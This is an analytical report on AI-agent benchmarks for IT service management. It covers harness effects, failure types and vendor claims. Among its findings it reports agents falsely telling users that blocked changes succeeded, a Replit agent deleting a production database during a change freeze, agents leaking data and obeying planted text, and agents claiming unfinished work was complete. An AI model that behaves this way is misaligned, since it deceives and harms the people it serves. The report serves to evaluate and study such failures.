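- Pi is an open-source harness that starts with four tools (for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands), and Real Python's *Pi* puts its instructions and tool descriptions at under 1,000 tokens.
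- Codex is OpenAI's own coding harness, which programmers can run from the command line.
- Claude Code is Anthropic's, with long instructions, dedicated tools for searching and editing files, and automatic shortening of the history.

Zechner (2025), who wrote Pi, had found Claude Code too large. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, he complained that he had no use for 80% of Claude Code's functions and that its instructions and tools changed with every release.

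In Atomicwork's runs, Opus 5 scored seven points higher with Pi than with Claude Code, and it also cost less. The GPT models' scores differed by only a point or two between Codex and Pi, and the company doesn't say which harness gave the higher scores.

The company says the same models scored a few points better in a minimal open-source harness than in their providers' own, and concludes that a lean harness beats a bulky one in this setting. Only the Opus results clearly support that conclusion. The GPT models gained a point or two, which could be chance, and Grok and GLM apparently ran only in Pi.

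The effect on Opus is probably real, at least on these 89 tasks. The leaderboard's margins suggest that repeating a run would change its score by about two points, and Opus scored higher with Pi at all four thinking levels. The reason is less clear. Claude Code's long instructions may distract the model from IT work. Atomicwork may also have connected the simulated applications to the two harnesses differently, but its page doesn't describe the connections.

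Pi has no such advantage in coding. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* compared the same three harnesses on 64 programming tasks:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 solved | 31 solved | 28 solved |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 solved | 33 solved | 32 solved |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the results may slightly overstate Pi's performance because imec excluded runs in which one or two Pi agents got stuck repeating themselves. The costs differed more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, renting the hardware for all 64 tasks cost about $23 in Codex and $45 in either of the other two harnesses.

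Liu and Han tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5, though not in Pi. On 391 coding tasks, it scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. If anything, it did slightly better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, whereas Opus 5 did worse in that harness on ITSMBench.

### When an agent stops to ask a question

The largest harness effect in IT service work comes from Vibrant Labs' benchmark, also called ITSMBench. Its 53 tasks take place in a simulated service management system with about 20 linked tables, which cover areas such as incidents, changes, deadlines, knowledge articles and permissions. The agent gets 93 tools and a written company policy.

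Each task is a conversation in which a language model plays a colleague and opens with a request, such as setting up a new employee who starts today. The agent can reach this colleague only through a messaging tool. Messages and other tool calls count towards the turn limit.

The score has two parts, and the agent has to pass both. In one, the grader runs a reference solution on a fresh copy of the system and compares the resulting database, record by record, with the one the agent left. In the other, an AI judge checks the conversation against a list of statements about things the database can't show.

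Vibrant Labs ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 15 of the tasks. The model sometimes asked a question such as "shall I proceed?" in ordinary text instead of through the messaging tool. Claude Code treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the model's turn, so the program exited and the colleague never saw the question. This ended eight of 14 conversations early, one of them after a single step, and the score for the run was 0.00.

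Vibrant Labs then resumed the agent whenever it stopped before the conversation had ended. All 15 conversations finished, and the score rose to 0.33 (five of 15 tasks).

Early stopping may not account for the whole increase. Six conversations in the original run also scored zero without ending early. An agent with a one-in-three chance on each task would fail six in a row about 9% of the time, so the first run may also have been unlucky. But the other eight of the 14 trials measured how the harness handled a question that someone could have answered on a real service desk, rather than whether the model could do the work.

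The benchmark now reports separately whether each conversation reached its end, so testers can spot this problem. Vibrant Labs also publishes the same tasks on two other testing platforms. A recorded run gets the same score on all three, but scores from live runs are not comparable, because each platform drives the agent differently.

Atomicwork doesn't say what happens in its benchmark when an agent ends its turn with a question. If the trial ends there, some of the failures may have the same cause.

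### A harness that another agent improves

The harness can also raise scores when someone adapts it to the work. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness*, automated this. Their August study began with Stirrup, a general-purpose harness from Artificial Analysis, and left the model itself unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on all the tasks and sort them by how it failed.
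2. Let a coding agent read the records of some of these runs and propose one change to the harness, such as a clearer tool description.
3. Try the change on a single failed task, and drop it if the task still fails.
4. Score it on a second group of tasks, whose records the coding agent never sees, and keep it only if the results improve.
5. Repeat from the improved harness, and finally test it on tasks that played no part in the search.

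The coding agent may not write answers or the content of the checks into the harness.

One of their three tests used 103 ITSM tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym. After 12 accepted changes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.3% to 43.7%, or from 24 tasks to 45. The share of individual checks it passed rose from 34.5% to 72.8%. It also made far fewer tool calls, and the cost per task fell from $1.23 to $0.58.

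The gain was 15.1 points on the tasks held out for the final test, compared with 22.0 on the tasks used in the search. So the harness was partly fitted to the tasks it was developed on, but most of the improvement carried over to new ones.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then gave the same harness to other models without adapting it again:

| Model | Default harness | Evolved harness | Gain (points) |
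|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.6% | 31.1% | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.2% | 38.8% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 43.7% | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.8% | 48.5% | 10.7 |

These scores cover all 103 tasks, including those used in the search, so the gains on new tasks would probably be smaller. But in the evolved harness, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 did in the default one, and the much smaller Qwen model matched GPT-5.5's default score. A leaderboard that mixed the two harnesses would rank these models in the wrong order.

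Much of the gain came from fixing a poor connection between the agent and the server behind these tasks. The server rejects requests that contain certain blank fields, so the evolved harness removes the blanks before sending them. It also hides misleading fields. Other changes spelled out rules, for example that an incident's priority has to change together with its impact and urgency. An IT department could reasonably give its own agent the same help.

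Codex already cleans up tool descriptions in a way that prevents many of the rejected requests. It scored 41.7% without evolution, solving two fewer tasks than the evolved harness. Pi scored about 21% on the same tasks, even after an automatic method had improved its instructions. Codex solved almost twice as many tasks as Pi, probably with the same model, GPT-5.4.

That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that lean harnesses do better on IT work. On Atomicwork's benchmark, the GPT models did about equally well in Codex and Pi. It is more likely that a harness has to handle the particular server's requirements, and that its size matters much less.

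### The usual size of the effect

Gains of 20 points are unusual between harnesses that both work properly. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, gives a better idea of the normal range. In July, the Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed six models both in their developer's harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
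| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The average difference, ignoring direction, is about four points. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

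Faulty tasks can also produce what looks like a harness effect. Version 2.1 of the test repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had allowed too little time or memory. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 before the repairs and 6.3 points higher after them.

The newest models may depend less on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% with the Codex harness on Snorkel AI's table and 87.27% with the Terminus 2 harness in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). But a different organisation ran each test, and scores this high leave less room for a difference.

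Liu and Han compared changing the harness with rerunning the same test. On their 45 hardest coding tasks, a typical harness change and a typical rerun each altered 13% of the results, while changing the model altered 26%. The differences mostly cancelled out in the total score, and no harness was consistently best across the seven models.

Larger comparisons seem to disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range of scores between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) used 100 coding tasks and found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models, and that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons.

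The choice of models explains much of this conflict. Shi and colleagues included models as weak as GPT-5 nano alongside the leading ones, which made a wide range between models likely. In the other test, the models were at most five points apart in any one harness. The harness therefore matters most when the models are close, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard. The 7.8 is also a ratio of variances, which are squared. In points, the typical spread between harnesses in that test was a little under three times the spread between models.

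Under strict grading, stronger models' scores don't necessarily depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and found that, on a lenient measure, the scores of higher-scoring models generally varied less between harnesses. It found almost no such pattern in the share of tasks with full credit, the measure closest to ITSMBench's.

### What a model's rank can tell a buyer

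ITSMBench's leaderboard ranks each model together with the harness it ran in. If two models ran in different harnesses, a gap of less than about five points is weak evidence of which model is better. A gap of ten or more probably reflects a difference between the models, provided both harnesses were properly connected to the applications.

At high thinking, the leaderboard order would probably be the same if every model had run in Pi. Opus would lead Grok by more, and a change of a point or two wouldn't alter either GPT model's rank. At medium thinking, Grok in Pi leads Opus in Claude Code by just over a point. Opus did better in Pi at that level too, so it could well lead if both ran in Pi.

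Models are safer to compare when they run in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Terra with both running in Codex, and Grok leads GLM with both running in Pi. But StarHarness shows that a harness can help one model more than another, so the size of a lead may differ in another harness.

A company choosing an agent should test the model in the harness it plans to use, connected to its own systems, and run the same tickets more than once. It should check for rejected requests and for runs that ended with an unanswered question before blaming the model for a failure. Both problems are often cheap to fix, and a more expensive model may not fix either.

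It should also repeat the test after updating the harness, because an update can raise the cost of every ticket even if the agent solves just as many. One release of Claude Code disrupted a model's reuse of text it had already processed. imec measured reuse of about 30% with that release and 97% with the repaired one. ITSMBench's leaderboard names the harness but not its version.

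## What goes wrong when agents fail?

Atomicwork sorts the failures it saw on ITSMBench into six types, in the order they arise on a ticket: accepting the reporter's diagnosis, settling on a familiar explanation, inventing a procedure, acting too much, acting too little, and leaving the job half finished. It describes each type in a sentence and gives no examples from its trials, but other tests have produced several.

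### Getting the cause wrong

An agent that accepts the reporter's diagnosis treats the symptom in the ticket and never looks for the cause. Suppose someone in HR enters the wrong end date for an employee's contract, and the directory disables her account overnight. She writes that her VPN program is broken and asks for a new copy. The agent reinstalls the program and closes the ticket, but she still can't connect because her account is disabled.

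*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar weakness. A user asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to check two Slack channels first. The ticketing system lists the ticket as solved, but planted messages in both channels say that someone reopened it. Sixteen of 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted that the ticketing system still listed the ticket as solved but reported it as open. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't treat the messages as true in any of its three runs. Because the user told the agents to check Slack, the result probably overstates how readily they rely on hearsay.

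Other agents do look for a cause but stop at the first one that resembles something from their training. In another invented case, an employee can't join the office Wi-Fi the day after changing her password. The usual reason is that the laptop has saved the old password, so the agent tells her to enter the new one. But her laptop's security certificate has expired, which the agent could have found in the network logs.

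Malay and colleagues describe a real run on EnterpriseOps-Gym that went wrong in much the same way. A technician had fixed a VPN fault and needed a draft help article linked to the incident. Two incidents had the same number, and the agent's search returned the one from a different company. That incident was still open, described another fault and was assigned to another technician. The agent accepted it because the number matched. It also published the article instead of saving it as a draft, because the tool publishes by default.

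When no runbook covers a case, an agent may make up a plausible procedure instead of looking up how the company handled similar cases. Atomicwork calls this hallucination. Suppose a contractor leaves during a lawsuit, and the company has no runbook for that. The agent disables the account, wipes the laptop and deletes the mailbox, which would be reasonable for an ordinary departure. The agent could have learned from earlier tickets that the legal team keeps such mailboxes as evidence.

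### Getting the fix wrong

Atomicwork uses "acting too much" to mean making a confident change without checking what still depends on the thing being changed. For example, an agent might disable an account that nobody has logged into manually for a year, and so stop the nightly payroll export that runs under it.

The best-known real case comes from programming. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such incidents, reports that an agent from the AI coding company Replit ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. A company founder who was using the agent said it had deleted the production database.

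An agent can also do too much by repeating a correct action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test of customer service and other business tasks, describes an agent that completed a $15.50 purchase twice. The agent's reply and sequence of actions passed their checks, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

Agents can also fail by acting too little. The agent works out the right fix but, unless a policy spells out the action, only leaves a note or escalates the ticket. For example, it might confirm a locked-out employee's identity and find out why the account locked, but then write "recommend unlocking" in the ticket instead of unlocking the account. The runs in which Vibrant Labs' agent asked "shall I proceed?" and got no reply look similar, but in those runs the harness ended the conversation.

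Finally, an agent may find the true cause and stop halfway through the repair. In the HR task from Malay and colleagues where the agent never closed the employee's case, it created the feedback survey the user had asked for but left two tasks open and a request unapproved, then declared the work complete.

An agent can fail a task by missing one small step. In a customer service example, the agent found a retired help article, published it, linked it to the case, created a missing support group and assigned the case to the right person. Company policy requires a case to be marked "pending" once it has a linked article. The agent left it as "new", so it failed the task despite passing four of the five checks.

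### How strong is the evidence for the six types?

Atomicwork doesn't say how often each type of failure occurred, which models were prone to it, or how failures were classified. The types also overlap. The agent that reinstalled the VPN program accepted the wrong diagnosis, but it also left the employee's account disabled, which could also count as unfinished work. The examples from other tests make it believable that these failures happen, but they aren't enough for a manager to decide which problem to fix first.

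Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied failures more systematically on ITBench, the test of IT operations work. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, they used a published list of 14 failure patterns to label 310 runs by three models. Failed runs usually showed several patterns at once, averaging 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. The models also failed in different ways, so a fix for one could be useless for another. For example, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

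Sebin and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones, which showed that some apparent mistakes are harmless. Kimi-K2, for example, repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. The strongest predictor of failure was poor verification, where an agent declares a fault fixed without checking. (The article calls poor verification fatal in one place and recoverable in another.) Atomicwork reports no such comparison, and agents may well settle on familiar explanations just as quickly in the trials they pass, where those explanations happen to be right.

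Atomicwork says agents fail because a model matches the opening of a ticket to a workflow and runs that workflow without building a picture of the company's systems, whereas a human engineer has an intuition for whether evidence really explains the problem. The record of a run can show that an agent stopped investigating, but the claim that it lacks this intuition is an interpretation, and Atomicwork reports no trials with human engineers to support it. The tasks contain traps that should fool even a careful reader, so some engineers would presumably fall for them too.

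Other explanations fit at least as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled between no thinking and the highest thinking level, so some failures at the lower levels came from too little reasoning. Agents also start each ticket without the knowledge an engineer gains from years at a company, which a new employee would lack too. Giving agents a short description of which systems depend on which would test this. If they then avoided most of the traps, the problem would be missing information more than missing intuition.

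### What EnterpriseOps-Gym adds

Malay and colleagues read through a sample of runs in which agents made partial progress and then failed. They found four recurring patterns:

- The agent creates a record without first looking up what it depends on. In one case it added an HR topic without fetching the list of categories, so the topic belonged to none.
- It changes a record's status but skips the follow-up actions that company policy requires.
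- It passes an identifier to a tool without checking that it is the right one.
- It declares the task complete before it has taken every step.

EnterpriseOps-Gym doesn't give frequencies for these patterns either. Skipped follow-ups and early claims of completion match Atomicwork's unfinished jobs, but missing lookups and wrong identifiers are clerical errors that Atomicwork's list hardly covers. The difference may arise because EnterpriseOps-Gym's tasks usually specify what the agent should do, so more of the difficulty lies in keeping records accurate.

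Malay and colleagues counted which checks agents passed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the checks into three kinds: whether the agent did what the user asked, whether the database remained consistent, and whether the agent followed the rules on permissions and procedure.

| Domain | User's goal | Consistent records | Permissions and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSM | 53.7% | 50.6% | 30.0% |
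| Customer service | 58.3% | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| HR | 63.2% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hybrid | 60.0% | 72.5% | 61.1% |
| Drive | 75.1% | 87.8% | 66.7% |
| Calendars | 71.5% | 62.5% | 76.1% |
| Email | 70.9% | 76.5% | 79.2% |
| Team workspaces | 82.3% | 90.0% | 81.3% |

The researchers conclude that agents struggle most with permissions and procedure. That is clearly true in ITSM, where agents passed only 30% of those checks, the lowest figure in the table. In email and calendars, however, agents did best on permissions and procedure, though those two figures rest on only 12 and 19 samples. An agent that handles a company's calendars well may therefore still break the rules for closing an incident.

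### Requests that an agent should refuse

EnterpriseOps-Gym also includes 30 tasks that nobody can complete. The agent may lack a necessary tool, a policy may forbid the request, or the request may depend on something unavailable, such as an inactive user. To pass, the agent must decline without changing anything it shouldn't, and each task has about ten checks for such side effects. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at low thinking, passed 53.9% of the time.

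That figure dates from March 2026. With only 30 tasks, the standard error could be as high as nine points, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable. It is also suspicious that GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher at low thinking than at high (50.0%), because it completed only 6.7% of the ITSM tasks at low thinking, against 21.7% at high. An agent that tends to do little will avoid side effects on impossible tasks even if it doesn't recognise that they are impossible.

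There seems to be no newer result on the same 30 tasks, which Artificial Analysis left out of its runs.

The closest newer figures come from a different test. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks by taking tasks that agents could solve and removing tools that every successful run had used. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, wrongly carried on in 23.5% of them, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, in 73.9%. On the tasks from τ-bench, the closest of the four sources to service desk work, five of the nine models carried on more than 85% of the time.

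These models were told to judge whether each task was possible before starting, an advantage that an agent on a real service desk might not have. A missing tool is also easier to notice than a policy that forbids the request. Cheng and colleagues cut wrongful continuation from 54.6% to 17.5% by having one agent plan and another carry out the plan. They call 54.6% an average, but their nine models average about 49%, and 54.6% is DeepSeek V4 Pro's figure, so the improvement may apply only to that model.

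### Why caution has a price

A company can't cure both excessive action and excessive restraint by telling its agent to be more careful, or less. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the choice as a threshold. The agent estimates its chance of being right and passes the ticket to a person if that chance is too low. How low is too low depends on the cost of a wrong action (W) and the cost of escalating (E). If a correct action costs nothing, the agent should act when its chance of being right is above:

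1 − E / W

Suppose escalating a request costs $10 in technician time. If wrongly unlocking an account costs $40, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% sure. If deleting the wrong database costs $10,000, the agent should be more than 99.9% sure before deleting one. An agent that is 95% sure in both cases should therefore unlock the account but escalate the database deletion. A general instruction to be careful raises the threshold for both, so it prevents some wrong deletions but also leaves more employees locked out.

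The agent would do better to use a different threshold for each action, but current agents don't seem good at this. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for running software systems and found that they tended to act and barely considered how much damage was possible. On shared systems, such as those that route traffic or release new software, the rate of actions beyond the intended scope reached 60–77%.

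A test that checks only for harmful actions can give a high score to an agent that does very little. Banerjee and colleagues tested agents on 165 tasks that explicitly prohibit certain actions. The agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but fully passed only 66.8%. In 73.5% of the failed trials, the agent did nothing prohibited but left out required work or did it incorrectly. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have obeyed the rules only because they never got far enough to break one.

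Sadon and colleagues deal with this by giving some tasks a "safe twin". In one task, a customer's comment falsely says that the company has approved a 20% credit, and the agent should report that the company hasn't approved it. In the twin, staff did approve the credit, so an agent that refuses to confirm it fails. Nova Pro and GPT-6 Astra had similar violation rates, between 22% and 24%, but GPT-6 Astra did the task correctly in 88 of 123 runs and Nova Pro in only 30. Atomicwork says it grades both unsafe changes and unfinished work, but doesn't publish separate results for them.

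### What written policies and approvals change

A written policy is most useful for keeping agents from doing too little. If the policy says that the service desk may unlock an account after checking the employee's identity, the agent doesn't have to decide whether it has the authority. The prompt for Nadia Rahman's malware alert is much vaguer and tells the agent only to contain whatever needs containing. By contrast, the sample ITSM prompt in EnterpriseOps-Gym says that the agent need not ask for confirmation. This probably reduces needless escalations, but it may also discourage an agent from stopping when it should.

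Written rules are less reliable for preventing an action, as the Replit case shows. A company can enforce them by withholding permissions, so that the software rejects the change whatever the agent decides. Sadon and colleagues did this in their test with a gateway that blocked every change. In most tasks, the gateway also returned a message that nothing had changed. The agents could do no damage, but in 290 runs they made false claims, typically by telling a customer or colleague that the blocked change had gone through. An employee wrongly told that her access is back may not report the problem until she needs that access.

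Under an approval rule, the agent prepares a change and a person confirms it. This works only if the person can spot a mistake. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests burden the people who answer them, and that escalation fails when those people lack the context, time or expertise to judge. A manager who doesn't know about the payroll export would probably approve disabling the account it uses. Approval is therefore most useful for changes that affect shared systems or are hard to undo, provided the agent also shows what it checked. Routine unlocks can go through under a written policy instead.

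The harness affects how often an agent asks the user questions. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the same small OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. The paper also recommends that users name the exact system to change, which takes almost no effort and removes the kind of ambiguity that agents handle worst.

### Does the benchmark prove that trusting agents invites a breach?

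Atomicwork's chief executive, Vijay Rayapati, said in the company's announcement that ITSMBench "proves" that blindly trusting an AI agent is "an invitation for an enterprise security breach". He also called leading models "completely blind" to the security dangers hidden in a company's workflows.

The benchmark tests security work, and three of its five roles (Access, SecOps and Compliance) involve it directly. Rahman's alert is a security incident, and another task involves a red team. Some verifiers also check for unsafe changes.

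But ITSMBench's headline result counts a duplicate ticket the same as a missed intruder, so it doesn't measure breaches. ITSMBench gives no pass rates for security tasks or for the verifiers that detect unsafe changes, so the published scores don't show how many failures were dangerous. It also gives no figure to support "completely blind". If the proportion in CRM-Agent-Bench held on ITSMBench, about three quarters of failures would involve no prohibited action. That comparison is rough, because Claude Opus 5 passed 86.4% of CRM-Agent-Bench's ITSM tasks but only 46.07% of ITSMBench in Claude Code. A failure with no prohibited action can still be dangerous, for example if the agent doesn't disconnect an infected laptop.

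Causing a breach also differs from failing to stop one. An agent that grants payroll access to an impostor causes a breach, whereas an agent that leaves Rahman's attacker in place prolongs an existing one. Atomicwork's failure types don't separate the two, and none of them describes an agent leaking data or obeying an attacker's instructions.

Sadon and colleagues provide more direct evidence for Rayapati's concern than a score of 50.56%. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, or 11%, agents sent or tried to send sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. In 266 runs, they believed or obeyed planted text. A company should expect lower rates on ordinary tickets, because each task in the benchmark contains something meant to mislead the agent. Still, all 19 models fell for planted text at least once, which is a good reason to restrict what an unsupervised agent can read and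 send.

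## How far can the result be trusted, and what does it say about real service desks?

Rayapati's company makes its money from AI agents for IT departments, so it has a stake in how buyers interpret the benchmark. The scores are probably sound, because code calculates them from the final databases. But they are a poor guide to how many tickets an agent would close on a real service desk, where much of the work is easier than these 89 tasks.

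### What the makers stand to gain

Atomicwork concludes from the results that companies should combine several models and shouldn't trust an agent blindly. Both conclusions suit its products. Atomicwork sells AI coworkers under the slogan "Any harness. Any model." and adds budgets, permissions and a record of everything each coworker does. A company that could get by with one good model in a free harness would have less reason to buy these products.

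Some analysts share vendors' doubts about single agents. Laske, Shetty and Matchett (2026), in *Hype Cycle for ITSM, 2026*, a report from the analyst firm Gartner, write that current agents aren't reliable enough for a broad range of tasks, and that splitting a process among specialised agents often works better. The experimental evidence for combining systems is weaker. In Malay and colleagues' tests, giving each part of a task to a separate agent cancelled most of the benefit of planning. *Before the Ticket* (2026), a study of a support assistant for users of Purdue University's supercomputers, combined documentation search with a model trained on old tickets. On 400 real tickets, the combined answers were no better than those of the separate tools.

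Atomicwork didn't put its own product on the leaderboard, which lists only other companies' models in three general-purpose harnesses. The omission may be innocent, since few people would believe a company that ranked itself first on its own test. But buyers therefore know how often the models fail in those harnesses and have no evidence that Atomicwork's coworkers, which run on such models, fail less often.

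There is little evidence from other sources. The software review site G2 has a standard task test for IT support agents, but its *Atomicwork* page marks the product "Not evaluated". At the product's launch in June, The Next Web's *Atomicwork launches AI workers that IT departments can hire, budget, and audit* noted that nobody had independently tested whether the product's controls would satisfy large companies, and that Atomicwork doesn't disclose how many customers it has. The company's home page displays an "AI resolution rate" of 80% but gives no method, so the roughly 30-point gap between that figure and the benchmark's 50.56% doesn't show that the product outperforms the models.

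The company's interest is more likely to have influenced the choice of tasks and the wording of the announcement than the scores.

### What outsiders can check

The tasks and environments are open, so anyone with a few hundred dollars can rerun them, try another harness, or read a verifier and object to it.

Nobody outside the two companies seems to have published such a run by early December 2026, almost four months after the release. That isn't strong evidence against the benchmark, since Artificial Analysis (2026) also took about four months to publish its runs of EnterpriseOps-Gym.

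A rerun could confirm the scores, but showing that the 89 tasks resemble a real service desk's work would require comparing them with a large sample of actual tickets.

### The limits of the test

Atomicwork has published no score for human technicians, so it is hard to say how bad the best agent's 50.56% is. The makers' own solutions pass every check, but the people who wrote them knew where the traps were. The best agent would be close to human performance if experienced technicians who were new to the simulated company passed 60% of the tasks, but only about half as good if they passed 95%. Finding out would not be very expensive, since three technicians who each spent 45 minutes on every task would need about 200 hours in total.

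Comparisons with people are weak in other work too. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) tested a support agent that runs on employees' computers at a large company. The researchers, who work at Amazon, report that it diagnosed faults at least four times faster than human support. The agent's median diagnosis time was 36.5 seconds. For human support, the researchers had only the total length of each contact, a median of 26.5 minutes, and assumed that a tenth of it was spent on diagnosis. They also report 39% fewer "interaction rounds", but this compares 11 internal steps by the agent with 18 messages between an employee and a technician. Neither figure shows whether the agent or human support was right more often.

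ITSMBench deliberately includes traps that make its tasks harder than those in an ordinary queue. The traps represent the cases that cost a company most, and one missed intruder can outweigh hundreds of correct password resets. The score can reasonably be read as a stress test result. Atomicwork doesn't say how often such traps occur on real service desks, so a manager can't convert the score into an expected loss.

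Agents can make mistakes safely in the simulated software, but real systems time out, reject logins and change without notice. In the Amazon pilot, which ran on real computers, 95.3% of the agent's 1,586 tool calls succeeded. About 75 failed, or roughly one for every two sessions. If ITSMBench's simulated software always responds, it is easier for agents to use than real systems in this respect.

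ITSMBench has 89 tasks spread over five roles, or about 18 per role. The total score has a sampling error of four or five points, and the small number of tasks matters even more for a single role. A security manager, for example, has too few tasks to judge how well agents handle security.

Publishing the tasks also lets later models train on them. If a model has memorised some of the 89 tasks, its score will overstate its ability. This doesn't affect the August scores, because the makers tested those models before releasing the tasks. Some benchmark makers keep tasks private to guard against this, as Artificial Analysis does with 19 of the 59 in ITBench-AA, but Atomicwork says it has released every ITSMBench task.

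Practice on similar tasks, by contrast, can teach a model to do the work. Appen sells 500 such tasks, some more than 100 steps long, as *ITSM RL Tasks & Verifiers*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that leading AI labs were considering spending more than a billion dollars on simulated training environments. ITSM scores could therefore rise faster than general ability. A company would still benefit as long as its own tickets resemble the practice tasks.

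### From 89 tasks to 100 tickets

The number of tickets an agent would close at a real desk depends on the desk's mix of tickets, including the L1 questions that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that agents answer 90% of L1 questions correctly and solve 50% of hard cases, meaning L2 and L3 tickets as difficult as ITSMBench's. Routine requests with a clear policy, such as access to a common application, fall between these two groups. The table shows how many of 100 tickets agents would solve at three invented desks, depending on how well the agents handle routine requests.

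| Hypothetical desk | L1 questions | Routine requests | Hard cases | Solved at 80% of routine requests | Solved at 60% of routine requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service desk | 50 | 35 | 15 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Queue left after a chatbot has taken the questions | 0 | 60 | 40 | 68 | 56 |
| Infrastructure team | 0 | 20 | 80 | 56 | 52 |

The number of tickets agents close ranges from 52 to about 81 in 100, although their success rate on hard cases stays the same. Across the whole service desk, agents would close just three fewer tickets in 100 if they solved only 30% of the hard cases instead of 50%.

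The benefit is smaller if the manager counts hours instead of tickets. Suppose a technician needs 5 minutes for a question, 15 for a routine request and 90 for a hard case. The 15 hard cases then take almost two thirds of the desk's time. With 80% success on routine requests, agents would close about 81% of the tickets but save only 62% of the work, assuming their failures create no extra work.

Common performance measures could make this desk look worse. Forrester, another analyst firm, points out that measures such as average handling time date from when people handled every ticket. In this example, technicians would be left with the slow cases, so their average time per ticket would rise from 21 minutes to 41, even though their total workload would fall by 62%.

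The mix also affects which model to buy. Signal65 recommends GLM-5.2 as the best value for a service desk with well-organised data, yet the model scored under 20% on ITSMBench. Both results could be right, because a cheap model may be good enough for routine requests but nearly useless for finding an intruder.

### What companies report

Companies most often publish a deflection rate, roughly the share of requests that never reach a person. Vendors define it differently. In *Ticket deflection vs. resolution*, Marshall, a marketing executive at the support software company Zendesk, describes deflection as routing people away from human queues, which doesn't always solve their problem. The vendor Harmony counts only requests resolved without a technician, and warns that the deflection rate is the service desk measure "most likely to be quoted dishonestly".

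The difference can be large. If 1,000 employees ask for help and 300 never reach a technician, a company could report 30% deflection. If 100 of those 300 gave up, the rate would be 20% under Harmony's definition.

A resolution rate depends on the definition of "solved", and it may include tickets that an agent closed wrongly. Counting reopened tickets catches some of these mistakes, but only those that somebody notices. Atomicwork's home page shows response time, satisfaction and several other measures, but not the share of tickets that are reopened.

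Fortune (2026) collected several customers' figures in May, in its coverage of ServiceNow's annual conference. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published others for Atomicwork's customers. ServiceNow's figure for its own staff appears in Atomicwork's *The 7 Best AI-Driven Service Management Platforms for IT Ops Teams*, a guide for buyers. All of them come from vendors or their customers:

| Organisation | Figure | What it describes |
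|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | over 90% | Its own employees' IT requests that AI resolves |
| City of Raleigh | 98% | Deflection of employee requests |
| Docusign | 90% | A target for resolving IT tickets without people |
| Atomicwork's customers | 65% | Ticket deflection |

Raleigh's 98% may represent a small number of requests. The city says it saved the equivalent of one month of staff time, or about 160 working hours. If each request would have taken a technician five minutes, that is only about 1,900 requests. ServiceNow also says its AI closes cases 99% faster than people do, but that doesn't show the cases were closed correctly.

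In its guide, Atomicwork sensibly advises buyers to treat vendors' deflection rates as ceilings and to measure resolution as well. It expects deflection of 20–60% of L1 volume in practice. The 65% that AWS reports for Atomicwork's own customers is above that range.

The Chinese company Tencent uses a more informative pair of measures for an assistant that supports its data platform. *SiriusHelper* (2026) tracks both the share of conversations that still end in a ticket and the total number of tickets. If the assistant only attracted extra conversations, the share would fall but the number of tickets would not.

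### What surveys and studies add

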